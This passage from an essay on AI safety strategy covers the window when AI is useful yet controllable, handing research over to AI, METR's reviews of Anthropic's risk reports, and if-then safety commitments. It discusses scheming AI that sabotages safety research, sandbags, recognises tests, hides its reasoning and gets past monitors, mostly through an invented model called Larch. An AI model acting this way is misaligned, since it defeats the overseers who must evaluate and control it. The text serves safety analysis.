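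If control failed before the handoff level, AI would for a time be too capable to control but not yet capable enough to manage its own development. A company could stop before its AI became too capable to control, and one with a large lead probably should. If the company's lead were short, Larsen and Greenblatt would accept some risk of losing control earlier on, in order to have more time to make the handoff safe. This depends on their judgement that competitors would otherwise create a greater danger. If control failed even before the threefold mark, AI would never be both useful and controllable, and the argument for control would lose most of its force.

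Better safeguards can raise the highest level of ability that a company can control. Research can also lower the handoff level by improving how AI is trained in conceptual work, such as judging a strategy when no experiment can settle the question. A company could then hand off to a model that was weaker overall. If AI stays poor at conceptual work, it might speed up ordinary research enormously before it is fit to take charge.

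Larsen and Greenblatt recommend handing off to AIs at the lowest sufficient level of capability by default, because AIs at that level could probably handle development, outside risks and strategy better and much faster than people. But a handoff provides little protection against scheming, so the company needs strong evidence of alignment first. Handing off puts the company in Carlsmith's "spicy zone" immediately, even though its AI is no more capable than before. Control can give the company time to decide on a handoff and AI labour to prepare for it, but it can't replace alignment.

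People can automate alignment research without a handoff. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes AI doing this research at least as well as the best human experts while people continue to supervise. The AI could proceed without waiting for approval, and people would step in only when they found a problem. This might avoid some of the delay from checking, as long as people could still recognise problems.

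Larsen and Greenblatt suspect that companies won't make a clear choice. They expect companies to scale too fast and insist on keeping people involved for too long. Eventually people would be too slow to follow events, and the AI would be in charge without anyone having decided to put it there. They think this is more dangerous than a deliberate handoff because nobody would have checked beforehand whether the AI was fit for the job.

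A company that rejects a handoff has few good alternatives. It could stop scaling, let competitors overtake it, and offer them its safety research, but they might not use it. It could also use controlled AI to develop whole brain emulation, which runs a copy of a human mind on a computer, so that the mind could work at AI speed. With very low confidence, Larsen and Greenblatt guess that this would take three to five years of enormous investment after fairly powerful AI arrives. A company with a lead of a few months would be very unlikely to manage it.

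Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI #197* (2026) that many people said they opposed giving the future to AI, which would go further than handing over the management of AI research. He agrees, but points out that opposing a handover is not a plan. He thinks that once someone has built a superintelligence, the known alternatives to a handover all look even worse, and he takes this as a reason not to build one.

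### How long the range might last

The range is defined by ability, so how long AI spends in it depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI would once have taken three years to cross it. At twice that pace, crossing it takes eighteen months, and at ten times that pace, less than four months. If progress is still accelerating, AI will move fastest through the upper part of the range, where it is both most useful and hardest to control.

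In October 2025, Cotra described a window of 12 months, two years or perhaps six years before "everything goes totally crazy". Her plan requires the window to last at least six months or a year without an extraordinary slowdown, and some warning that it is approaching. The plan would fail if AI reached some threshold of generality and became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, because people might not notice in time.

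Her estimate is most often shortened to "perhaps a year or less", a phrase from Wiblin's introduction to the interview. The phrase describes the time between the automation of AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence, which differs slightly from the useful and controllable range. That range could start earlier, because AI may become very useful for safety before it has automated research, and it could also end earlier, because control may fail well before superintelligence. An earlier start would lengthen the range and an earlier end would shorten it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

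The forecasts became much shorter in November 2026, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic may therefore be close to the threefold mark for research labour, or past it.

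Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

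Lifland and colleagues do not say how long AI will stay controllable, but these arrival dates suggest a rough length. If the range begins about now and a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, people may have around a year to use AI that is very helpful but does not yet outperform them at research. Control might last longer if the safeguards are good, or it might fail sooner.

The forecasts differ, even within the group. Its simpler methods put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while its main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He advises preparing for 2027, but not with a plan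 that fails if nothing decisive happens that year.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Here "naively" means that she was describing where a simple extrapolation leads. Mother Jones found that most people who worry about such risks still think the extreme ones are more likely a few years away.

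All these estimates are uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusion. The acceleration also surprised the people who had studied the question most closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lifland's median date for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in response to one report, and the next could move it back.

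Uncertainty about how long the range will last still favours early preparation. A company that plans its control measures for several years will be badly unprepared if the range lasts ten months, but it would lose comparatively little by preparing for ten months and having longer. People can also make the range last longer by slowing AI development. Cotra hopes they will pause at the start of rapid self-improvement, since she thinks 12 months would not be enough to get everything in order.

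### Objections to using AI for safety

Even a long range would be of little use if AI couldn't do good safety work within it. Carlsmith takes three objections especially seriously: people may fail to evaluate the work, the AI may selectively sabotage it, or any AI capable of doing it may already have dangerous options.

If people can't tell good safety research from bad, they can neither train an AI to do it well nor know when to rely on the results. Carlsmith replies that some research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Researchers can judge some work mainly by whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. Other work is like ordinary science, in which they can run experiments, compare the results with predictions and check the mathematics. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people mostly have to think about it and argue, as philosophers have long done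 without agreeing on very much.

Much alignment research is like ordinary science, and Carlsmith would automate this part first. AI could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest. For instance, it could study whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they find hard to check. AI can also help people evaluate the research, though Carlsmith doesn't know how much. He doubts this help would let crowdworkers evaluate new work in string theory.

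Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, because the same problem makes other sciences hard to automate. But progress in AI research can often be measured with a score, so companies may automate that research long before they can evaluate difficult alignment work. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for experiments but much less so for conceptual work. If conceptual questions decide whether superintelligence is safe, a mistake in plausible-looking research could be very harmful.

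Sabotage makes evaluation harder. A scheming AI might work honestly on making AI more powerful but do poor work on safety. Even reviewers who caught every fault could not see good research that the AI had withheld. Carlsmith thinks scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use, or that developers might detect or prevent it. Otherwise, they would have to get good research out of schemers, which Carlsmith finds quite scary. Doing so would probably require strong ways of checking the work itself.

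In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that alignment is the worst thing to ask an untrusted AI to work on, and that other defences would be easier. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do poor work on biodefence too. It would also have a reason not to help people think more clearly, since they might work out that it was misaligned. A company therefore can't avoid sabotage simply by giving the AI a different safety project, but it might reduce the damage by choosing projects whose results people can test directly, such as repairing known software faults.

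The objection about dangerous options is that an AI capable enough to help with safety would also be capable enough to disempower humanity. People would then need to align it before using it, without help from AI labour. Carlsmith's description of the range partly answers this, since an AI's options depend on what people have done to restrict them. He also expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could do alignment research as well as top human experts. A rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem eventually, so that its successors shared its aims.

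That suggests useful AI arrives no later than dangerous AI, but not that it arrives much earlier. Carlsmith accepts that dangerous AI could even come first. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to take this possibility seriously. A more capable system as reckless as the Hugging Face agents might do enormous damage without being good at alignment research or caring what came after it.

### More than one kind of ability

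A diagram with levels on a single line treats ability as one quantity. Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, called this an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one for a toy model as long as people remember it is one. Real AI systems are much better at some things than others. In 2026 the best models could break into a hardened network without help. A year earlier, Cotra had found AI far less useful for her work on strategy and grants than for her friends' machine learning research.

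Uneven abilities could eliminate the range even if the average level looked right. Cotra imagines systems that are brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else, including safety research. A company would see progress accelerate and know it had perhaps six months left, but its AI would be no use for the work it needed. The specialised systems might then discover a way to train a far more general one. Cotra does not think this is inevitable, because much safety research resembles machine learning research, and a company could use AI that is good at AI research to improve the AI's weaker skills.

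The opposite kind of unevenness could help. An AI excellent at checking code but poor at long-term planning might be very useful for safety and fairly easy to control. A developer might therefore widen the range by choosing which abilities to train, as well as by strengthening safeguards. Commercial pressure probably works against this, because customers want AI that can carry out long, complicated plans.

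Wentworth had more serious doubts about the idea of a highest level of AI that a company can deploy safely. A real company has tired staff and poor internal communication, so it can't safely use as capable a system as a company that did everything right could. Its limit may be well below the one that its best engineers could reach in principle. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned several of these complications in an earlier essay and left them out of the diagram for simplicity.

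The limit also differs between companies. Wentworth points out that humanity's survival depends on every developer's limits, so one company could keep its models within its limit and still be harmed if a competitor exceeded its own.

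## What evaluations of early transformative systems must show

A company can't keep its models within safe limits unless it can measure how dangerous they are and how well its safeguards work. Evaluations, the tests it runs on a model, can answer three different questions:

- Could the AI cause the harm if it tried?
- Does it tend to try?
- If it tried, would the safeguards hold?

Evaluations of early transformative systems must address ability, inclination and safeguards. METR studied the first two separately in its June 2026 progress report. To study ability, it set agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. To study inclination, it charted incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and by how deceptive it was.

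The early-danger view makes it more urgent to test an AI's capabilities and safeguards than its inclination to cause harm. The view concerns what early systems will be able to do, and control is supposed to work whatever the AI's goals are. Testers can also study capabilities and safeguards by telling a model to cause as much harm as it can. That method doesn't work for inclination, because causing harm on request shows only that the model follows instructions. Testers instead have to give the model a chance to misbehave and watch what it does, which is informative only if it would do the same when unobserved.

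### One model through all three tests

Suppose a company wants its new model, Larch, to do safety research but worries that Larch might spoil the research on purpose. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The company first tests whether Larch is able to do harm. Testers give it 40 finished research projects and tell it to redo each one so that the project reaches the wrong conclusion without the reviewers noticing. Larch succeeds 12 times, so it is clearly able to do this kind of harm. If it had never succeeded, the testers would have had to ask whether it was failing on purpose to look harmless. They could have trained it on the task to see whether its score jumped. They could also have compared the result with its daily work, because Larch could hardly pretend to be unable to write code that it writes for the company every day.

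To test inclination, the testers give Larch 2,000 research tasks that it could sabotage, without mentioning sabotage. It sabotages none of them. If those tasks were a fair sample of its real work, the company could be 95 percent confident that Larch sabotages fewer than 3 tasks in 2,000. That would still allow up to 150 sabotaged tasks a month if Larch did 100,000.

But the sample may not be fair, because in many of the transcripts Larch wrote that the task looked like a test. A scheming Larch that recognised the tests would behave well and score zero, as an honest Larch would, so the company can't use the score to tell which one it has.

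The test would be more informative if Larch recognised only some of the tasks as tests. Suppose it recognised 1,800 and believed the other 200 were real. A schemer with a 2 percent chance of sabotaging each task it believed was real would have about a 98 percent chance of giving itself away at least once. A patient schemer is harder to catch, because it might do nothing until it was sure that an opportunity was both real and valuable. To catch it, the testers would have to fake such an opportunity convincingly.

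Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, already lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The same issue was METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, which it reviewed in March. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Claude did in the 2026 break-ins when it treated real companies as part of an exercise. Tests may therefore understate the danger from a scheming model and overstate the danger from a reckless one.

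Uuk and colleagues found that the most robust evidence on deception came from experiments that observed models' behaviour. Tests of what models know about themselves were hard to interpret, because a model may be repeating things it memorised. They recommend that regulators who require evaluations prioritise tests of behaviour.

Last, the company tests its safeguards. It switches on all its monitors and again tells Larch to sabotage 40 projects. Larch succeeds once, the monitors catch it 30 times, and the other nine attempts fail unnoticed. If the company withdraws Larch the first time it is caught, the chance that Larch succeeds before then is 1 in 31, or about 3 percent. If the company instead retrains Larch a little after each catch, without changing its behaviour much, and puts it back to work, the chance of at least one success before the twentieth catch is nearly half. How much the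 monitors protect the company therefore depends on what it does when they catch something.

A weak attack can make safeguards look better than they are. Larch might hold back when told to play the attacker, or the testers might not think of the approach a real schemer would choose. Still, the company now knows that Larch could do the harm and that its monitoring would catch most attempts. It doesn't know whether Larch would try. On the early-danger view, the company should act as though Larch might, and keep the monitoring on. If it had run only the inclination test, it might have switched the monitoring off because of the perfect score.

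Inclination tests are still worth running, and a company that plans a handoff needs them. They can catch a model that is reckless and doesn't try to hide it, which is the kind of failure developers saw most often in 2026.

### How to tell that a system has become transformative

Larch's testers knew which ability they were worried about. It is harder to tell when a system has become transformative, because the definition depends on how much the system speeds up research, and a single test can't show that.

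Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, are the easiest evidence to collect and, in Cotra's view, the least informative. She told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that scores on a benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, and then flatten as models solve nearly everything. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, and the pattern repeats. She didn't think that even perfect scores on every benchmark that existed at the time would show that an AI could take over the world.

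Once a model gets nearly everything on a benchmark right, the benchmark can't show how far the model has passed the level it tests. This has already happened to some of the tests that matter most here. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, and the company is now noticeably less confident in its "low" rating for the risk from automated research.

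Evaluators can keep measuring progress by combining many benchmarks into an index and tracking how fast it rises. METR did this for its November assessment, using Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

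Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a more basic limitation of the index. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at everything else. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Outsiders could not have made the calculation, because it relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed.

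An index shows how fast models are improving but not why. Researchers can ask users how much AI is helping them. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide gains. Someone who spends half the week coding, and now codes 12 times as fast, finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. In its own May survey of AI users, METR asked separately about speed and the value of what people produce, since people might use AI to speed up work that was hardly worth doing.

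A controlled experiment would be much better evidence. METR ran one in which software developers could use AI on only a randomly chosen subset of their tasks, and found that AI slowed them down. Cotra described this result in 2025 and did not expect it to stay true. The Decoder reports that METR would find an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI extremely informative, but hard to organise. A company in a race has an obvious reason not to make its researchers work without AI, even part of the time.

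In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who listed the figure among things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its talk of caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

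There are several reasons to be careful with the 26 percent. Claude models may rate Claude's work too generously, although the same bias would presumably have been present in February. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as leading a piece of work, and the most important work may be in the other 74 percent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

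The share of the work that AI does also doesn't determine how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI help also doubled the speed of the remaining work, research would go 2.7 times as fast with the same share. The share is more useful as a sign of who is running the research. If it keeps rising, the company may be drifting towards handing its research over to AI without anyone having decided to.

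### What companies should report

Cotra thinks the best evidence is observed productivity, meaning that a company sees itself discovering things faster than it used to. She calls this "a very late but also very clear signal". By the time anyone is sure of it, the acceleration is under way, and the people who see it first work at the company. She would therefore like AI companies to publish:

- the highest benchmark scores that any internal model has reached, every three months, whether or not a product is coming out;
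- how much they use AI internally and for what, including how much of the code it writes;
- the share of changes to their code that AI mostly wrote and AI also mostly reviewed;
- how much higher-level decision-making they leave to AI in practice;
- staff estimates of the speed-up, and the results of any internal experiments;
- their most worrying misalignment incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs.

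The share of code that AI both writes and reviews is especially informative because it reflects people's trust in AI as well as AI's ability. Cotra argues that research can't go extremely fast while people still have to approve everything, so this share would have to rise first.

Companies have reasons to refuse. If a company reports fast progress, competitors will try to copy it; if it reports slow progress, investors may lose heart. Reports of a lying model are embarrassing. Cotra suggested that a third party could publish combined figures for the industry, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess each company's figures. Telling only the government would be better than nothing, but she doubts that an office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the data quickly enough, or that anyone would listen if it raised the alarm. She would rather that well-known sceptics could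 look at the numbers themselves and change their minds in public.

Anthropic's August report shows what a public evaluation can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

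The difference between "not yet two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic had tied a warning threshold to a doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, a finding the public learned of in November.

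### METR's review of the case for low risk

In the same August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Most of the argument's eight main claims correspond to the questions about ability, inclination and safeguards.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harmful things unnoticed. It also claims that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is either very unlikely or, if it appears only in certain contexts, not very harmful in expectation. It claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of these kinds of misalignment. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has thought of the right dangers and that nobody is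 likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

Anthropic is much less sure of its safeguards in the worst case. In the report, it calls them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were thoroughly misaligned and nobody knew. Its safety case therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such model exists. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it tried to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. None of these is decisive alone, and Anthropic rates two of them as making hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify calling it "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness. A model that could recognise tests might undermine at least two of them, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models also comes partly from testing.

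In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July had been low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

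This was a fairly light review, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and could not investigate inside the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

It is reasonable to trust the claim that a model's ability is limited more than the other parts of the argument. People can see those limits in its daily work, where it gets stuck, loses track of long plans and makes mistakes that users have to fix. A model would have to keep up a very demanding act to fake these limits. Evidence about its aims comes largely from tests it may recognise, and METR had just found the evidence about the safeguards disappointing.

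An argument that an AI system is safe because it is too weak to get past its safeguards holds only while the system remains that weak. Even if the system fails to get past them in repeated tests, those tests don't show that the same safeguards will contain a more capable system.

AI models improve quickly. By the time METR published its review of the July models, Anthropic had finished training a more powerful successor and had finished, or was about to finish, another. At the doubled pace METR measured, the three months in between brought roughly as much progress as six months had before. Anthropic warns in its report that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get bigger. OpenAI's models went from failing on the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network to beating it in only a few generations.

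A company that relies on its model's weakness for safety should say exactly which inability it is relying on, and keep testing whether the next model still has it during training. It also needs a second argument ready for when the first one fails. That argument could rest on safeguards that have survived a determined attack, or on much better evidence about the model's aims.

This matters more for early transformative systems than for the systems before them. A model that makes research labour three times as fast must be able to carry out long and difficult projects without much help, and the argument from weakness depends on models lacking many of the abilities this requires. The argument may work well for models that aren't yet very useful, but it will probably stop working around the time that developers are supposed to start relying on control instead. METR's review suggests that in July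 2026 Anthropic could not yet show that its control measures were ready.

METR has more than once accepted a reassuring conclusion while criticizing the argument for it. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Being right about low risk without a good argument is fine while the risk is low, but it gives little reason to expect that the company would notice when the risk rose.

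### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Developers learn much of what they know about their models by reading the models' reasoning. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. In the invented example, the company learned that its inclination test was nearly worthless only because Larch wrote that the tasks looked like tests. If Larch had not written this, the company would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to doubt it.

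This source of evidence is getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In another experiment, the institute told models to escape weak simulated containment. Recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions.

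Those models were following instructions, so the findings are about ability and safeguards and don't show that any model is inclined to hide its reasoning. But they weaken the claim that models lack covert abilities, which is close to the part of Anthropic's argument that METR found most convincing. A model that can work through a hard problem without writing anything down could in principle work through a harmful plan the same way.

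*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), partly explains this. It found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better pretraining is one of the main ways developers make models more capable, so if the pattern continues, they may lose some visibility into how models reason with each new generation, even if they are careful.

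They can also lose it through carelessness. If a company rewards or penalises a model for what its reasoning says, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it then does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises Anthropic for exposing its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot". Companies can avoid this mistake more easily than the trend that Wang and colleagues found.

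The UK institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Until they can, developers will have to rely more on tests that don't depend on it, such as safeguard tests in which the monitor sees only the model's actions. Recent models have become harder to catch in these tests.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can judge an evaluation only if they can see how the company ran it, and most of the relevant evidence stays inside the company. In a pilot described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from agents they used internally. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished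 models.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have this access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

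Much will depend on what the companies redact. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of research speed-up shows the difficulty, although it was a separate project under different terms. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where Anthropic had cut something. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and so add to the risk METR was worried about. That argument is reasonable and will apply to much of the evidence about early transformative AI, so the public may often have to trust the assessors on it.

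The assessors' competence and independence then matter. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has itself disclosed connections that might require an accountant to give up an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

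METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. METR has said that Anthropic's case for low risk was inadequate and that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic, unlike a bank under examination, can presumably send its reviewers away.

The small number of assessors is also a problem. Security practitioners quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly welcomed the arrangement, but one, Jacob Krell, said six people can't audit a leading AI company. The six assessors will have an employee's access to an enormous volume of documents and will have to choose which ones to read. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people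 eleven weeks, and it mainly covered one question at one company.

Even a small outside team can prompt a company to investigate itself more thoroughly. After the first break-ins came to light, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for similar cases and found three incidents. In August, preparing material for METR led it to discover that the search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

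## When a safeguard has to be ready

An evaluation protects people only if a bad result makes the company act. Companies therefore try to decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability requires, and to commit to stopping if those safeguards aren't in place. Early danger makes such commitments harder to write, because the ability may appear inside the company long before customers see the model, and some safeguards take longer to build than the next model does.

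### The if-then form

The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, now called METR. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the general approach, in which a developer states what abilities its current protections can handle and when it would be too dangerous to continue. In October, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called these "if-then" commitments and urged the big companies to publish them promptly, to cover the period before governments finished writing regulations.

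Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, wrote a primer on it for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). His main example has five parts:

- **Threat:** someone with no relevant expertise uses an AI as a substitute for an expert adviser and produces a weapon of mass destruction.
- **Capability threshold:** the AI's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.
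- **Test:** ideally, novices would try to build the weapon with the AI's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use harmless stand-ins or, most often, quick sets of questions that are easier than the real task.
- **Required safeguard:** even a determined user reliably fails to get the advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model.
- **Consequence if it is missing:** the developer doesn't deploy the model, or even store it, until the safeguard is ready.

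The same form works for AI control. In the invented example of Larch, the threat is that the model spoils safety research. The company might set the threshold at one in ten wrong conclusions getting past the reviewers. Larch got 12 of 40 past them, so the company would have to keep it off safety research until the monitoring was working.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the danger soon thinks the safeguard will soon be compulsory, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to do little more than run the tests until then. Bengio and colleagues liked if-then commitments for a similar reason, because the rules tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks.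 But METR pointed out in 2023 that the compromise works only if the tests are accurate enough. If the tests miss the dangerous ability, the rule that the worried side agreed to never takes effect.

### From release to internal use to training

A filter that stops customers from misusing a model has to be ready when customers get the model. The release date matters little for safeguards against theft or against dangerous behaviour by the model itself.

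The first policies reflected this. METR wrote that a company unable to stop a model from helping with biological weapons should not deploy it, "including internally". Anthropic distinguished the danger of using a model from the danger of merely having one, and counted a model escaping during internal use as an example of the second. It committed to having containment measures, mainly security against theft, in place before it trained a model at the next level of danger, and deployment measures in place before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company. For models at that level, it also promised to monitor logs of all internal use and keep them for at least 30 days.

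Internal use matters much more on the early-danger view. An early transformative system is good at AI research almost by definition, so its developer has a strong reason to use it internally for months before selling it, or never to sell it at all. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as observing that companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A rule that applied only after release would not cover the period when such a model was doing most of its research.

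A safeguard sometimes has to be ready even before internal use begins. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests, while the companies were still finding out what the models could do. A test of a dangerous ability needs containment that would hold if the model had that ability.

Training can be dangerous for the same reason, since developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks. Theft is also a risk before training ends. A model learns most of what it knows before it learns to refuse harmful requests, so a thief who took it halfway through would get a knowledgeable model that doesn't refuse them. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore counted a model as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage of training.

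Filters for customers can therefore wait until release, but monitoring and access limits have to be working before the first internal use, including tests. Developers have to isolate the computers on which agents train, and have security against theft in place, before starting the training run that might produce the dangerous model.

### How far below the danger to set the trigger

Suppose a company will start building a safeguard when a model reaches a certain score on a test. If the company sets that score at the level where the danger begins, the safeguard will be late because it takes time to build. The test may also understate what the model can do, and the model may have passed the dangerous level since the last test.

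The company can calculate how much lower the trigger has to be. Let D be the dangerous level of ability, and u the factor by which tests understate ability. Let E be the number of months between tests, L the months needed to build the safeguard, and d the months in which ability doubles. Then:

trigger ≤ D / (u × 2^((E + L) / d))

In the worst case, a model scores just under the trigger, so the company does nothing for E months. The next test score passes the trigger, and the company needs L more months to build the safeguard. Over those E + L months, ability doubles (E + L)/d times, starting from a level u times higher than the first score.

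In an invented but plausible example, tests understate ability by a factor of 1.5, the company tests every three months, the safeguard takes six months to prepare, and ability doubles every four months. The trigger then has to be about one seventh of D, or 14 if D is 100. A model that scores just under 14 has a true ability of about 21. By the next test, three months later, its ability is about 35 and its score passes the trigger. Six months after that, its ability reaches 100 and the safeguard is ready. If ability doubles only once a year, the trigger can be about two fifths of D.

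The company could raise the trigger by testing more often. With monthly tests and a four-month doubling time, the trigger rises from a seventh to a fifth of D. Having the safeguard ready in advance would remove L and raise the trigger further, to two fifths of D. The company could also remove L by promising to stop making its AI more capable until the safeguard is ready.

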